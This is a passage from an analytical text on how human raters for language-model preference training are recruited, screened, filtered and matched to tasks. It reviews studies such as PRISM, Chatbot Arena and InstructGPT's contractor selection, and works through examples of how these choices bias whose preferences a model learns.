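The fullest open record of people choosing their own topics is PRISM, the source of the comparison about South Africa's president. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) recruited its 1,500 participants, all English speakers, through Prolific in late 2023. They aimed to match the UK and US samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Separate studies in 33 other countries kept those with the most Prolific workers from dominating the rest of the sample. Even so, the participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

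Each participant first completed a survey about their background, their use of language models and the behaviour they wanted from one. They also described their values and wrote instructions for an ideal model. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful responses at 86 to 89 on average, with little disagreement. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at only 54 on average, and answers varied widely.

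Participants then held two conversations about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the resulting score. The top-rated model continued the conversation, and the participant rated two of its responses at each later turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Its ratings can be converted into preference comparisons, with four scores giving six comparisons.

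Kirk and colleagues used software to sort most of the opening prompts into 22 topics. The type of conversation strongly affected the topic. After controlling for that, 11% of the estimated links between identity and topic were statistically significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people talked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. Older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people, and Black participants talked less about climate change than white participants. People in every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did.

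Despite these differences, the groups' topics overlapped heavily. Kirk and colleagues looked at small clusters of very similar prompts and found that 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked versions of "Does God exist?" In this dataset, letting participants choose their topics shifted each group's routing share without excluding any group. However, the participants had been told to cover three types of conversation, and groups might diverge more if people could choose freely.

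### Which model wins depends on the sample

Kirk and colleagues next ranked the models using participants who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. The models date from 2023, so the ranking is out of date, but it shows how much a result could depend on the people and topics in the sample. Some of the movement was probably chance, because the top ten models came out fairly even in random draws of 100 participants.

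The PRISM Alignment Dataset also applies its ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where anyone can compare two anonymous models. OpenAI's GPT models did much better there than in PRISM, and some open models did much worse. But the two groups of raters weren't doing the same task. Chatbot Arena's visitors are unpaid and ask more about coding and other practical tasks, and PRISM instructed its models to answer in 50 words or fewer, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to differences between the people.

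In a third experiment, Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew a group at random, took the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited various populations. Groups of 10 or 20 made worse choices than groups of 100. In the US, all-male groups chose models that suited the whole population less well than the models chosen by representative groups.

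The models chosen by groups of 100 white participants suited the US population slightly better on average than those chosen by 100 representative participants, but suited non-white people worse. One possible reason for the higher average is that a more uniform sample is less noisy, and the majority's favourite is often the favourite overall. An average over the whole population would have hidden the worse result for non-white people. No model came close to suiting everybody. When shown alongside three others chosen at random, the best model was the participant's favourite only 45% of the time.

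In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report a similar but much larger study, in which 23,404 people in the UK and the US compared 28 models on topics of their choice. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. These too are 2025 models that newer ones have overtaken. Petrova and colleagues, who work for Prolific, criticise public comparison sites for relying on self-selected users. Their own participants also selected themselves by joining Prolific, and weighting them to match the census can't correct for traits the census doesn't cover.

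Neither study shows that the groups would disagree about the same two responses. Suppose everyone has identical tastes, and a model wins 70% of comparisons about code and 40% of all others. If code makes up half of younger people's prompts and a tenth of older people's, the model wins 55% of comparisons in the younger group and 43% in the older one, only because the groups asked about different things. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed over 100,000 Showdown comparisons in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* and concluded that profession affects which models people prefer, and that topic doesn't fully explain the effect. But lawyers and engineers may write different prompts even on the same topic, which could explain the rest.

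### Who answers feedback requests inside a product

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) note in *Constraining Participation* that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' feedback on factual errors, along with other data, to train reward models for GPT-4. Most such feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one response, so it measures satisfaction with that response rather than a preference between two.

Very few users give feedback when rating is optional. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (*Reading Between the Lines*, 2025) followed 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 120 of 6,300 conversations. Even if each of those 120 conversations involved a different developer, at least two-thirds of the developers rated nothing.

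Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 to find out who gives feedback. Daily users were more likely than others to use the thumbs buttons, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments. Both links were weak. Of the 78 respondents who had given no feedback through the interface, about a third had not known they could. People who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development or to report on their own use, and raising social or ethical concerns was the least common of the listed motives. Because the researchers sought out people who had given feedback, the survey can't be used to estimate a response rate. It also doesn't represent ChatGPT's users then or now.

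Satisfaction may affect who gives feedback more than any of these traits do. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) warns that satisfied and dissatisfied users click a feedback button more often than neutral ones, and that actively asking for feedback brings in some people while annoying others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, cautions that its rated conversations may over-represent very good and very bad ones. These expectations are reasonable, but neither paper measured the effect. Measuring it is hard, as the Claude study shows, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so eventually there may be no unrated conversations left to compare them with.

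In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite an earlier document of their own about one deployed system. Only 34% of its ratings were positive, while they estimated true satisfaction at 83%. If both numbers are right, dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating. However, the 83% is a statistical estimate, and the new paper tests the method only on simulated feedback, using GPT-4's scores in place of users' opinions.

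A bias of that size doesn't necessarily change which of two models looks better. If unhappy users of both models are nine and a half times as likely to respond as happy ones, both models look much worse than they are but keep their order. The order can change when the bias varies with the task. Morandi and Viswanathan report that some types of interaction in the deployed system were over 28 times as likely to draw feedback as others, so a model that people use mostly for the types that draw complaints would look worse than an equally good model.

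Differences in who responds don't always produce differences in opinion. In a survey of chatbot users, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 81% of those who finished every section used chatbots daily, compared with 29% of those who stopped partway. The two groups' average satisfaction ratings for ChatGPT were 3.83 and 3.50, a gap well within what chance could produce. But only 20 of the people who stopped had rated ChatGPT, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

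### Do volunteers prefer different responses?

A direct test would be to pay people to answer comparisons they had skipped and see whether their choices matched the volunteers'. The nearest evidence comes from *VisionArena* (2024), which describes a public site for comparing models that can read images. Three experts, all PhD students, judged 100 comparisons that visitors had already voted on. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with visitors 72% of the time and with each other 77%, so volunteers chose much as the experts did on these comparisons. But PhD students may have a lot in common with the site's visitors, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public.

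Contributors to Scale AI's Showdown ranked GPT-5, OpenAI's leading reasoning model in 2025, well below its standing on other tests. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* analysis describes a follow-up in which the company assigned people to write prompts and compare GPT-5 with other models, so they couldn't choose whether to vote. In 846 comparisons, GPT-5 again lost to 11 of its 12 opponents. Voluntary voting therefore probably doesn't explain its low rank. However, the follow-up covered only one model, and it didn't repeat the original comparisons because the new raters wrote their own prompts.

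Volunteers' answers can also change over time, even among people who keep volunteering. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, or fewer than three each, so its voters could turn over quickly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million of the site's votes on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of votes rating both responses as bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month overall and by 1.9 points a month among voters they could follow for at least a month, so turnover can't fully explain the rise. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Over the densest part of the data, in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

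The log behind that study doesn't record age, education or profession, and it identifies voters by network address, so several people in one office can look like a single voter. Such votes can still influence models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that developers often obtain data from Chatbot Arena when their models take part in its comparisons. In its experiments, adding this data to a model's training examples raised the model's win rate on a test that closely tracks the site's ranking. Developers who train on the data are fitting their models to people's questions and tastes without knowing who those people are.

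## Screening tests and agreement filters

Visitors who vote on a public comparison site face few checks, but paid raters usually have to pass a test before they start and can lose the work later if their answers look wrong. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) list the usual methods: questions with known answers, measures of how often raters agree, and retraining or filtering when quality falls short. They add that preference data often have no correct answers to check against. The developer then has to use somebody's opinion as the answer key, so the test can fail careful raters who disagree with that opinion as well as careless ones.

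### How a test selects for opinion

Typically, a rater answers some test comparisons, and the developer scores the answers against a key from its own staff or from the majority of other raters. Only raters who score above a cutoff get paid work. The developer can repeat the check later by hiding test items among the real ones.

A screening test works well when each comparison has a correct answer. Suppose the test has 20 comparisons and the pass mark is 15. Someone who guesses passes 2% of the time, while someone who is right 95% of the time almost always passes.

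Now suppose that only 12 of the 20 have a correct answer, and that the other 8 pit a cautious response against a bolder one. The raters come from the two equal groups in the earlier example, so members of A choose the cautious response 80% of the time and members of B 30% of the time. Everyone gets 95% of the clear items right. The result depends on which response the developer's staff marked as correct:

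| Key on the contested items | A passing | B passing | A's share of those who pass | Pooled signal for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious response | 99% | 31% | 76% | 68% |
| Bolder response | 13% | 95% | 12% | 36% |

The two groups do equally well on the clear items, so the difference in their pass rates comes entirely from their tastes.

If the answer key comes from the majority, the test amplifies the majority's existing view. Here the majority prefers caution, so the first row applies. A second test of the same kind would raise the pooled signal from 68% to 75%. By then, the chance that two raters agree on a contested pair would have risen to 63%, from about 50% before any testing. A developer who watched only the agreement rate would think quality was improving, although no rater had changed their mind or become more careful.

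Multimedia researchers discussed this problem before developers trained chatbots on preference comparisons. In *Crowdsourcing as self-fulfilling prophecy*, Riegler, Gaddam and colleagues (2016) ran a crowdsourcing experiment on subjective assessment tasks. They argued that the common practice of controlling contributors by the quality of their input can produce something like a self-fulfilling prophecy in such tasks. A researcher who expects a certain answer and discards the people who don't give it will get data that confirm the expectation.

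Some crowdsourcing customers instead screen on work history, accepting only workers who have completed a certain number of tasks. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) estimates that workers spend about 2.25 months of full-time effort on poorly paid tasks to qualify for better ones. Screening on work history doesn't test opinions, but it favours people who can afford months of bad pay or have no better option, and their preferences may differ from other people's.

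### How OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. OpenAI wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful output. The paper's appendix explains the screening in unusual detail.

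Researchers first marked a set of prompts and responses as sensitive or not. Sensitive content was anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political content. They then measured how often each candidate agreed with their labels. Candidates also ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. Finally, candidates wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.

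Finally, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally hire contractors based on demographic criteria, so it used this question to help cover a broad range of groups. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on sensitivity and on rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. The researchers made the final choice subjectively.

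Two of the four criteria for choosing InstructGPT's raters measured agreement with OpenAI's staff. This is a reasonable test of competence when one response contains a plain error, but when raters judge whether a political remark is sensitive, it also favours people who share the researchers' view. Selecting for shared views is the purpose of the test when raters stand in for the designers, a role Coyne calls extension. Ouyang and colleagues accept that InstructGPT follows the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers". But they also wanted raters who understood what different demographic groups prefer, and agreement with a few researchers is a poor measure of that.

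To find out whether InstructGPT suited only the people who had trained it, OpenAI hired a second group of contractors from the same vendors. This group took no screening test and supplied no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model OpenAI had started from, at about the same rate as the screened contractors did. They also agreed with each other more often (77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6%), so the screening doesn't seem to have produced an unusually like-minded team.

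The screened contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but this is limited evidence about their values. The gap in quality was so large that people who disagree about politics or caution could easily pick the same winner. Ouyang and colleagues ask for more work on inputs where people disagree about the right behaviour. Such inputs were also a small part of the data. Contractors marked 7.7% of the prompts in the reward model's training set as asking for opinionated content and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgment, so even a strong effect on those prompts would barely change an overall win rate.

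In another check, the researchers divided the training contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and used them to predict the fifth group's choices. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose answers the models had trained on. Because all five groups had passed the screening, the rejected candidates would have made a better comparison, and OpenAI already had their rankings from the test.

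More recent accounts give less detail about how developers test raters' judgment. The 2025 description of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference gives only the entry requirements mentioned earlier, such as a relevant degree. A degree requirement doesn't compare raters' taste with the researchers', but it still affects the feedback if graduates want different things from a chatbot than other people do.

### Careless raters or different ones

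A developer can also remove raters after they have done the work. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgment on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but the details in their appendix suggest a smaller number and raise doubts about what the filter removed.

The data come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people on Prolific rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. These are ratings of single prompts, not preference comparisons, but they are useful here because everyone rated every prompt, so differences between raters can't be due to different tasks.

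Ghafouri and colleagues gave each rater an inconsistency score and split the raters at the median. They then repeatedly drew groups of five raters from the full pool and from each half, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above the midpoint. Drawing only from the more consistent half reversed the full pool's verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11.

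Seventeen of 150 is 11%. The headline figure of 18.6% apparently adds the two results together, since 28 of 150 is almost exactly 18.6%. The paper's other headline figure, a 13-point shift in the average rating, is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. Removing 50 people at random would also have caused some of the reversals, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, aiming to take 64% from the middle three of eleven levels of harm.

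Even so, the gap between the halves is large. The less consistent raters were more permissive, so removing them makes the combined judgment stricter. Whether that is an improvement depends on why they looked inconsistent.

Some of the ratings look careless. One person gave the maximum score to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and zero to a very similar request in different words. Another gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic version. It's hard to think of values that would explain either pair of ratings. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

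But the filter that reversed the verdicts used a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues calculated the variance of each rater's scores on prompts about one theme, such as self-harm. They divided this by the variance they would expect from a random selection of the same rater's scores, and counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose one rater gives every prompt about self-harm a 90, while another gives 90 to requests for methods and 10 to questions about prevention. The first rater looks perfectly consistent because their scores don't vary within the theme. The second looks inconsistent and has a lower average, but may have read the prompts more carefully. The link between inconsistency and permissiveness could therefore come partly from some raters judging each request on its details while others react to the topic.

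Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the raters' inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and answer consistently on unambiguous items. They take this as evidence that many people lack settled opinions on difficult questions. But the inconsistencies could also come from attentive people drawing finer distinctions, in which case a developer has less reason to remove those raters.

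The removed half probably contained both kinds of people. The inconsistency scores also varied continuously, with no separate cluster of bad raters, so any cutoff would separate people with nearly identical scores.

Demographic records wouldn't have revealed the change. Age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. The ratings did vary with some of these traits. Li and colleagues found that people with more exposure to online toxicity tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to rate them as less harmful. But together, all the traits in that analysis explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. A developer could discard half the raters, keep much the same demographic mix, and still end up with a noticeably stricter pool. To detect this, the developer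 would have to compare the answers of the raters it kept with those of the raters it removed.

### Inferring attention from the favoured model

Ordinary users can't easily take a screening test. They write their own prompts, so the developer has no answer key, and they have no obligation to judge the same pair twice. Cai and Li propose filtering them by showing each user pairs of responses, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and recording how often the user picks the stronger model's response. Someone who clicks at random will pick it half the time.

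Their formula is

P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is the rate at which the population as a whole prefers the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. A user with η = 1 picks the stronger model at the population's rate, and a user with η = 0 tosses a coin. The method estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then uses each person's record to estimate their own η. The developer trains only on answers from users who seem attentive enough.

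For most of the analysis, Cai and Li assume that μ is known and the same for everyone. The ranking of users who have made the same number of comparisons then depends only on how often each picked the stronger model, not on what they asked or what the two responses said.

This can make an attentive user with unusual tastes look inattentive. Suppose the population prefers the stronger model 74% of the time, as in one of Cai and Li's pairings, but a careful user dislikes its style and picks it only 40% of the time. To fit this, the user's attentiveness, η, would have to be (0.40 − 0.50)/(0.74 − 0.50), or about −0.42. Attentiveness can't be negative, so the method treats this person as highly inattentive and ranks them below a typical user who answers at random.

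The paper's main experiments use 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, and keep the 80% who seem most attentive. In a hypothetical pool of this size, 280 users are careful and share the common taste, 60 are careful dissenters who pick the stronger model 40% of the time, and 60 choose at random. The filter would remove about 54 of the dissenters but only about 27 of the random choosers. Dissenters would fall from 15% of the pool to about 2%.

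Cai and Li's main experiments couldn't have shown this effect, because every attentive simulated user chose the response that the same reward model scored higher. The researchers also used that reward model's scores to evaluate the trained model. Under these conditions filtering helped. In the least favourable of four tests, it raised the trained model's win rate against its starting point from 67% to 68%, and in two others it added six points. When both responses came from the same model, the win rate stayed at 59%, because the user's choices then give no information about attention.

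The method can drop the assumption that everyone has the same μ. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account, which should help if people differ mainly in what they ask but can help less if they differ in taste. A careful user who picks each model half the time has the same record as someone who chooses at random, and only the content of their choices could distinguish them. Even a user who picks the stronger model 40% of the time is hard to identify from 50 comparisons. They would pick it about 20 times, compared with about 25 for someone choosing at random, and either number often varies by three or four by chance.

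The developer also needs an estimate of μ, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive in a population where μ is 60%, or mostly inattentive in one where μ is 100%. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few tens of comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts, which would again make a few insiders' preferences the standard for judging everyone else.

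### The case for filtering

Keeping every answer can also bias the result. Suppose 55% of people prefer the cautious response, but a fifth of all answers come from raters who always click the longer response without reading it. If the bolder response is longer, the cautious one gets only 0.8 × 0.55, or 44%, of the pooled answers, and the majority flips. Random clicks can't flip the majority on a single pair, but if they are more common on some pairs than on others, they can still distort the final ranking, as in the earlier example of P, Q and R.

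In Cai and Li's simulation, in the pairing where μ was 74%, training on everyone's answers gave a win rate of 60% against the starting model. The filter raised this to 64%, and a filter that knew each user's true attentiveness raised it to 67%. Removing careless answers therefore improved the model in this setting, even though it left less data. However, all the attentive users shared one taste, so there was no dissent among them for the filter to remove.

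A fairer filter would check whether raters give the same answer when they see an item twice. For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, this adds 500 answers to a job of 10,000 and $250 to a budget of $5,000. A rater who consistently prefers the unpopular response would pass this filter but fail one based on agreement with staff or the majority.

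Screening raters with repeated questions can still favour some opinions over others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks one response in 75% of contexts has a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. If the two answers are independent, that person will give the same answer twice only 63% of the time, compared with 91% for someone who picks it in 95% of contexts. A strict cutoff would therefore keep people with strong views and lose those who see merit in both responses. If the strong views are mostly on one side, the filter skews the training signal even though it does not check which side a rater is on.

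One suggested way to set the cutoff avoids much of this problem. The developer bases the cutoff on how much attentive raters vary on clear cases, such as a response that is obviously wrong or off-topic. If the developer also applies it only to repeats of such cases, careful raters should pass whatever their values. Some people who pass will still have no settled opinion on the contested comparisons, but the test won't have removed anyone for holding an unpopular opinion.

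## Matching tasks to raters by interest, taste or estimated skill

An attentive, consistent and honest rater may still know nothing about the subject of a task, such as cricket. Screening for carelessness doesn't solve this problem, so crowdsourcing researchers have long looked for ways to match each task to a suitable rater. Most of their methods are for questions with right answers. Newer work applies the same idea to preference comparisons, where a suitable rater may be one who knows the subject, shares somebody's taste, or simply agrees with the other raters.

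### What assignment methods optimise

On most crowdsourcing platforms, workers browse the open tasks and take the ones they like, first come, first served. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) reviews alternatives. Some methods choose which kind of task a worker gets, such as translation or image labelling, and others choose particular questions within a task. A third group decides how many answers each question needs, so that easy questions don't use up money needed for hard ones. A fourth allocates a fixed budget.

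The survey defines the goal of matching workers to tasks or questions as giving workers what they are likely to do well. That usually means accuracy, the share of answers that match the true one, though some methods also count cost or speed. Few account for whose answers they collect. One exception limits the chance that a single worker gets a large share of the questions and requires the errors to meet a chosen standard of fairness.

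*QASCA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2015) describes a typical system for choosing questions. It stores a probability for each possible answer to each question, and an estimate of each worker's accuracy. When a worker asks for work, the system calculates how much that worker's answer would raise the probability of the leading answer to each question, and assigns the questions with the largest gains. When the answers come in, it re-estimates the workers' accuracy and recalculates all the probabilities before the next worker arrives.

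The paper gives an example with six questions, each with two possible answers. The worker has already done questions 3 and 5, which leaves four:

| Question | Leading answer now | After this worker | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 92% | 12 points |
| 2 | 60% | 82% | 22 points |
| 4 | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 6 | 70% | 88% | 18 points |

These numbers are for a worker who is right 75% of the time and gives the leading answer. For question 1, Bayes' rule puts that answer's probability at 0.8 × 0.75 / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25), or 92%. If the goal is accuracy, the worker gets questions 2 and 4. In five real applications, the system's results were more than 8% better than those of competing systems.

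Matching by skill depends on estimates of each worker's accuracy. Some systems get these from hidden questions with known answers. Without such questions, a common method is expectation maximisation, which starts from a guess at the right answers, such as the majority's choices, and scores each worker against it. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to workers with higher scores, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

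This makes sense if each question has one true answer, as Zheng and colleagues assume. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that the older ways of estimating workers' quality don't carry over to preference comparisons, because these often have no such answer. Take the two equal groups from the earlier examples, in which 80% of A and 30% of B prefer the cautious response. Since the majority prefers caution, the method would treat the cautious response as the true answer and estimate an accuracy of 80% for members of A and 30% for members of B. An accuracy of 30% is below chance, so the formula counts a B member's vote for the bolder response as evidence against it. If two members of A choose the cautious response and three members of B choose the bolder one, the method gives a 99.5% probability that the cautious response is correct, even though most of the five chose the other.

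Another method in the survey sends some of the questions to everyone and uses the answers to estimate accuracy for subgroups defined by traits such as nationality, education and gender. The remaining questions go to the subgroup whose answers are expected to be most informative. Hettiachchi and colleagues consider this impractical for a large and varied workforce. They also warn that estimating performance from demographics can lead to discrimination, with some groups getting less of certain kinds of work. In preference training, those groups would lose influence on the model as well as pay.

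As of 2021, commercial platforms hadn't adopted the more elaborate methods, but they offered simpler tools that could have similar effects. Toloka, for example, let customers score workers' skill by their agreement with known answers or with the majority, and block anyone whose score dropped too low. Prolific offered more than 100 demographic filters.

### Facebook likes as a sign of knowledge

Estimating a worker's accuracy requires earlier answers from that worker. In *Pick-A-Crowd*, Difallah, Demartini and Cudré-Mauroux (2013) tried to match workers to tasks without any. They built a Facebook app, recruited more than 170 workers for it through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and recorded the more than 12,000 pages those workers had liked.

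They scored the match between worker and task in three ways. In the simplest, the customer chose Facebook categories, such as "Musician/band", and a worker's score was the number of pages they had liked in those categories. The second used the task description as a search query over all the liked pages, and counted each page it found as a vote for the workers who liked it. The third looked up the possible answers in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and favoured workers who liked closely related things, so a fan of Tom Hanks and Julia Roberts might be asked to identify a picture of Meg Ryan. The three or five workers with the highest scores received the task.

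Most of the tasks asked workers to recognise something in a picture, such as an actor, a footballer, a band or a scene from a film. There were six sets of 50 pictures with five possible answers each, plus 20 open questions about cricket. The best method, which used the search query and five workers, averaged 85% accuracy. The open market, where the first three workers to arrive did each task, averaged 66%, so the gain was 19 percentage points, or 29% in relative terms.

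Cricket questions account for much of the 29% relative gain. Workers on the open market got almost none of them right, while matched workers got 72%. Without cricket, matched workers average 87% and open-market workers 77%, which reduces the relative gain to 13%. Open-market workers did better on anime characters, by 94% to 84%, and the two groups tied at 60% on film scenes. The 29% also comes from the best of ten versions of the matching method, two of which averaged no higher than the open market.

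Workers with more than 30 relevant likes tended to be accurate, but some with few or none were accurate too, because many people never list their interests. Matching didn't remove self-selection, because the workers the system picked still decided whether to take part. They clicked on about 57% of the notifications the app sent them.

All of these questions had right answers, and a cricket fan is more likely to recognise a famous bowler. But fans may also want different things from a text about cricket. Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's users follow the sport, and that 80% of them prefer a long match report to a short one, compared with 40% of everyone else. Then 48% of all users prefer the long report. If the developer sends the comparison only to fans, 80% of the responses will favour the long report, even though a small majority of users prefer the short one. Fans would still be better at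 spotting a wrong score, so it might be better to ask them which report is accurate and ask a random sample of users which one they would rather read.

### Matching by taste

In *A Crowd of Your Own*, Organisciak, Teevan and colleagues (2014) used tasks with no right answers. They wanted to predict how much a particular person, whom they call the requester, would like something. Thirty Mechanical Turk workers rated 100 pictures of salt and pepper shakers from one to five stars. The researchers also collected 30 workers' ratings for each of two sets of 100 restaurant dishes, one from Boston and one from Seattle.

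Each worker took a turn as the requester. The researchers compared the requester's ratings with the other workers' on 20 random pictures, after subtracting each person's average so that generous and harsh raters were comparable. They then used the closest matches to predict the requester's ratings of the other 80 pictures. Without matching, another worker's rating was typically off by 1.64 stars for salt shakers and 1.5 to 1.6 stars for food.

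The three best workers out of 30, taken together, reduced the error by 46% for salt shakers, 32% for the Boston dishes and 25% for the Seattle dishes. But the researchers identified these three from the finished results, and a real requester would have to find them first. A more realistic procedure is to wait for ten workers, test them on the 20 pictures and keep the best match. This reduced the error by 18%, 29% and 31%. With only five workers to choose from, the reductions were 13%, 22% and 20%. (For Seattle, the best match among ten did better than the supposed best three among 30, which the paper doesn't explain.)

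Some of the 46% also comes from averaging. The average rating from three random workers was off by 1.51 stars on salt shakers, an 8% improvement without any matching.

The matched workers reproduced the requester's taste, as intended. This causes no skew in a model that serves only the requester, because the requester is the whole target population. The method also treats unusual people well. Organisciak and colleagues point out that an eccentric worker, whom other systems can mistake for a cheat, may be a perfect match for an eccentric requester.

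When a model serves many people, the choice of requester matters. OpenAI's screening of InstructGPT's raters was partly taste-matching, with its researchers as the requesters. Selecting raters who agree with staff can favour one group, as in the earlier screening example, and keeping only the best match favours that group even more. Suppose a researcher belongs to group A and prefers the cautious response 80% of the time. If everyone's choices are independent, another member of A will agree with the researcher on 68% of contested pairs and a member of B on 38%. After 20 test pairs, a typical member of A will have agreed on about 14 and a typical member of B on about 8. The best match among ten people picked at random will therefore almost always come from A. Raters selected this way will choose the cautious response in about 80% of the comparisons they receive, compared with 55% for the population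 as a whole.

Organisciak and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't require workers to share the requester's taste. Workers saw ten of the requester's ratings and guessed the others, earning a bonus for accuracy. Individual workers' guesses beat the baseline by 21% on salt shakers but didn't beat it on food. The average guess of five randomly chosen workers beat it by 34% on salt shakers, 9% on Boston food and 19% on Seattle food.

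Guesses can be checked against what the requester actually said, so the usual quality checks work again. A developer could show raters some of the target population's choices and pay them to predict the rest, and it might then matter less who the raters were. An earlier study that Organisciak and colleagues cite found that people with tastes closer to the requester's did not seem to guess better.

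However, the method did badly on a task closer to judging a chatbot's responses. Workers saw one film review in which the requester had highlighted the important parts, then tried to highlight other reviews the way the requester would. The average guesser did slightly worse than a worker who followed their own taste, while the best-matched workers did 20% better. A stranger can pick up the visible style of salt shakers from ten examples, but it's harder to see what somebody wants from a page of text.

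### Choosing the rater while the model learns

The methods so far select raters for what they know or like. Another line of research selects whichever rater will teach the reward model most. Its papers call raters "teachers" and use the skill formula introduced earlier. They call β, which determines how reliably a rater's choices follow the scores, the rationality parameter.

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) gave each of four simulated teachers a speciality. A teacher's β was highest for one type of comparison and fell as comparisons became less like it. The teachers judged short stretches of movement by a simulated cart balancing a pole and by a simulated two-legged walker. When each comparison went to a random teacher, the trained walker's average reward was 259. When each went to the teacher with the highest β for it, the average was 890. For the cart, the averages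 were 396 and 756, but that difference is much less certain because there were only five runs and a standard deviation of over 330 in each condition.

The program had every teacher's true β for every comparison, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge is impossible with real people. The experiment therefore shows how much a perfect matching system could gain on these tasks, not what a developer could achieve with estimates of β.

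Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a less reliable rater is sometimes the better one to ask. A perfectly rational rater always picks the better of two options, which shows which one is better but not by how much. A less reliable rater makes more mistakes when the gap is small, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. For example, a rater with reliability β = 10 picks the better response 99.3% of the time if it leads by 0.5, and 99.995% of the time if it leads by 1. Telling those rates apart would take hundreds of answers. For a rater with β = 1, the rates are 62% and 73%, which are much easier to distinguish.

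A standard statistical measure, Fisher information, captures this trade-off. One answer carries information about the score gap equal to

β² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that the rater picks the better response. If the gap is 1, this comes to 0.06 for β = 0.5, 0.42 for β = 2 and 0.17 for β = 5. The middle rater is worth about seven of the first and more than two of the last.

Barnett and colleagues tested the idea on a toy restaurant recommender with 21 simulated teachers, whose β values ranged from 0 to 4. For each question, the program chose the teacher whose answer it calculated would most reduce its expected error. Over 100 questions, this worked better than choosing teachers at random or always asking the most rational one. The program started with highly rational teachers to establish which restaurant features were good or bad, then moved to less rational teachers as it refined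 its estimates of how good or bad each one was.

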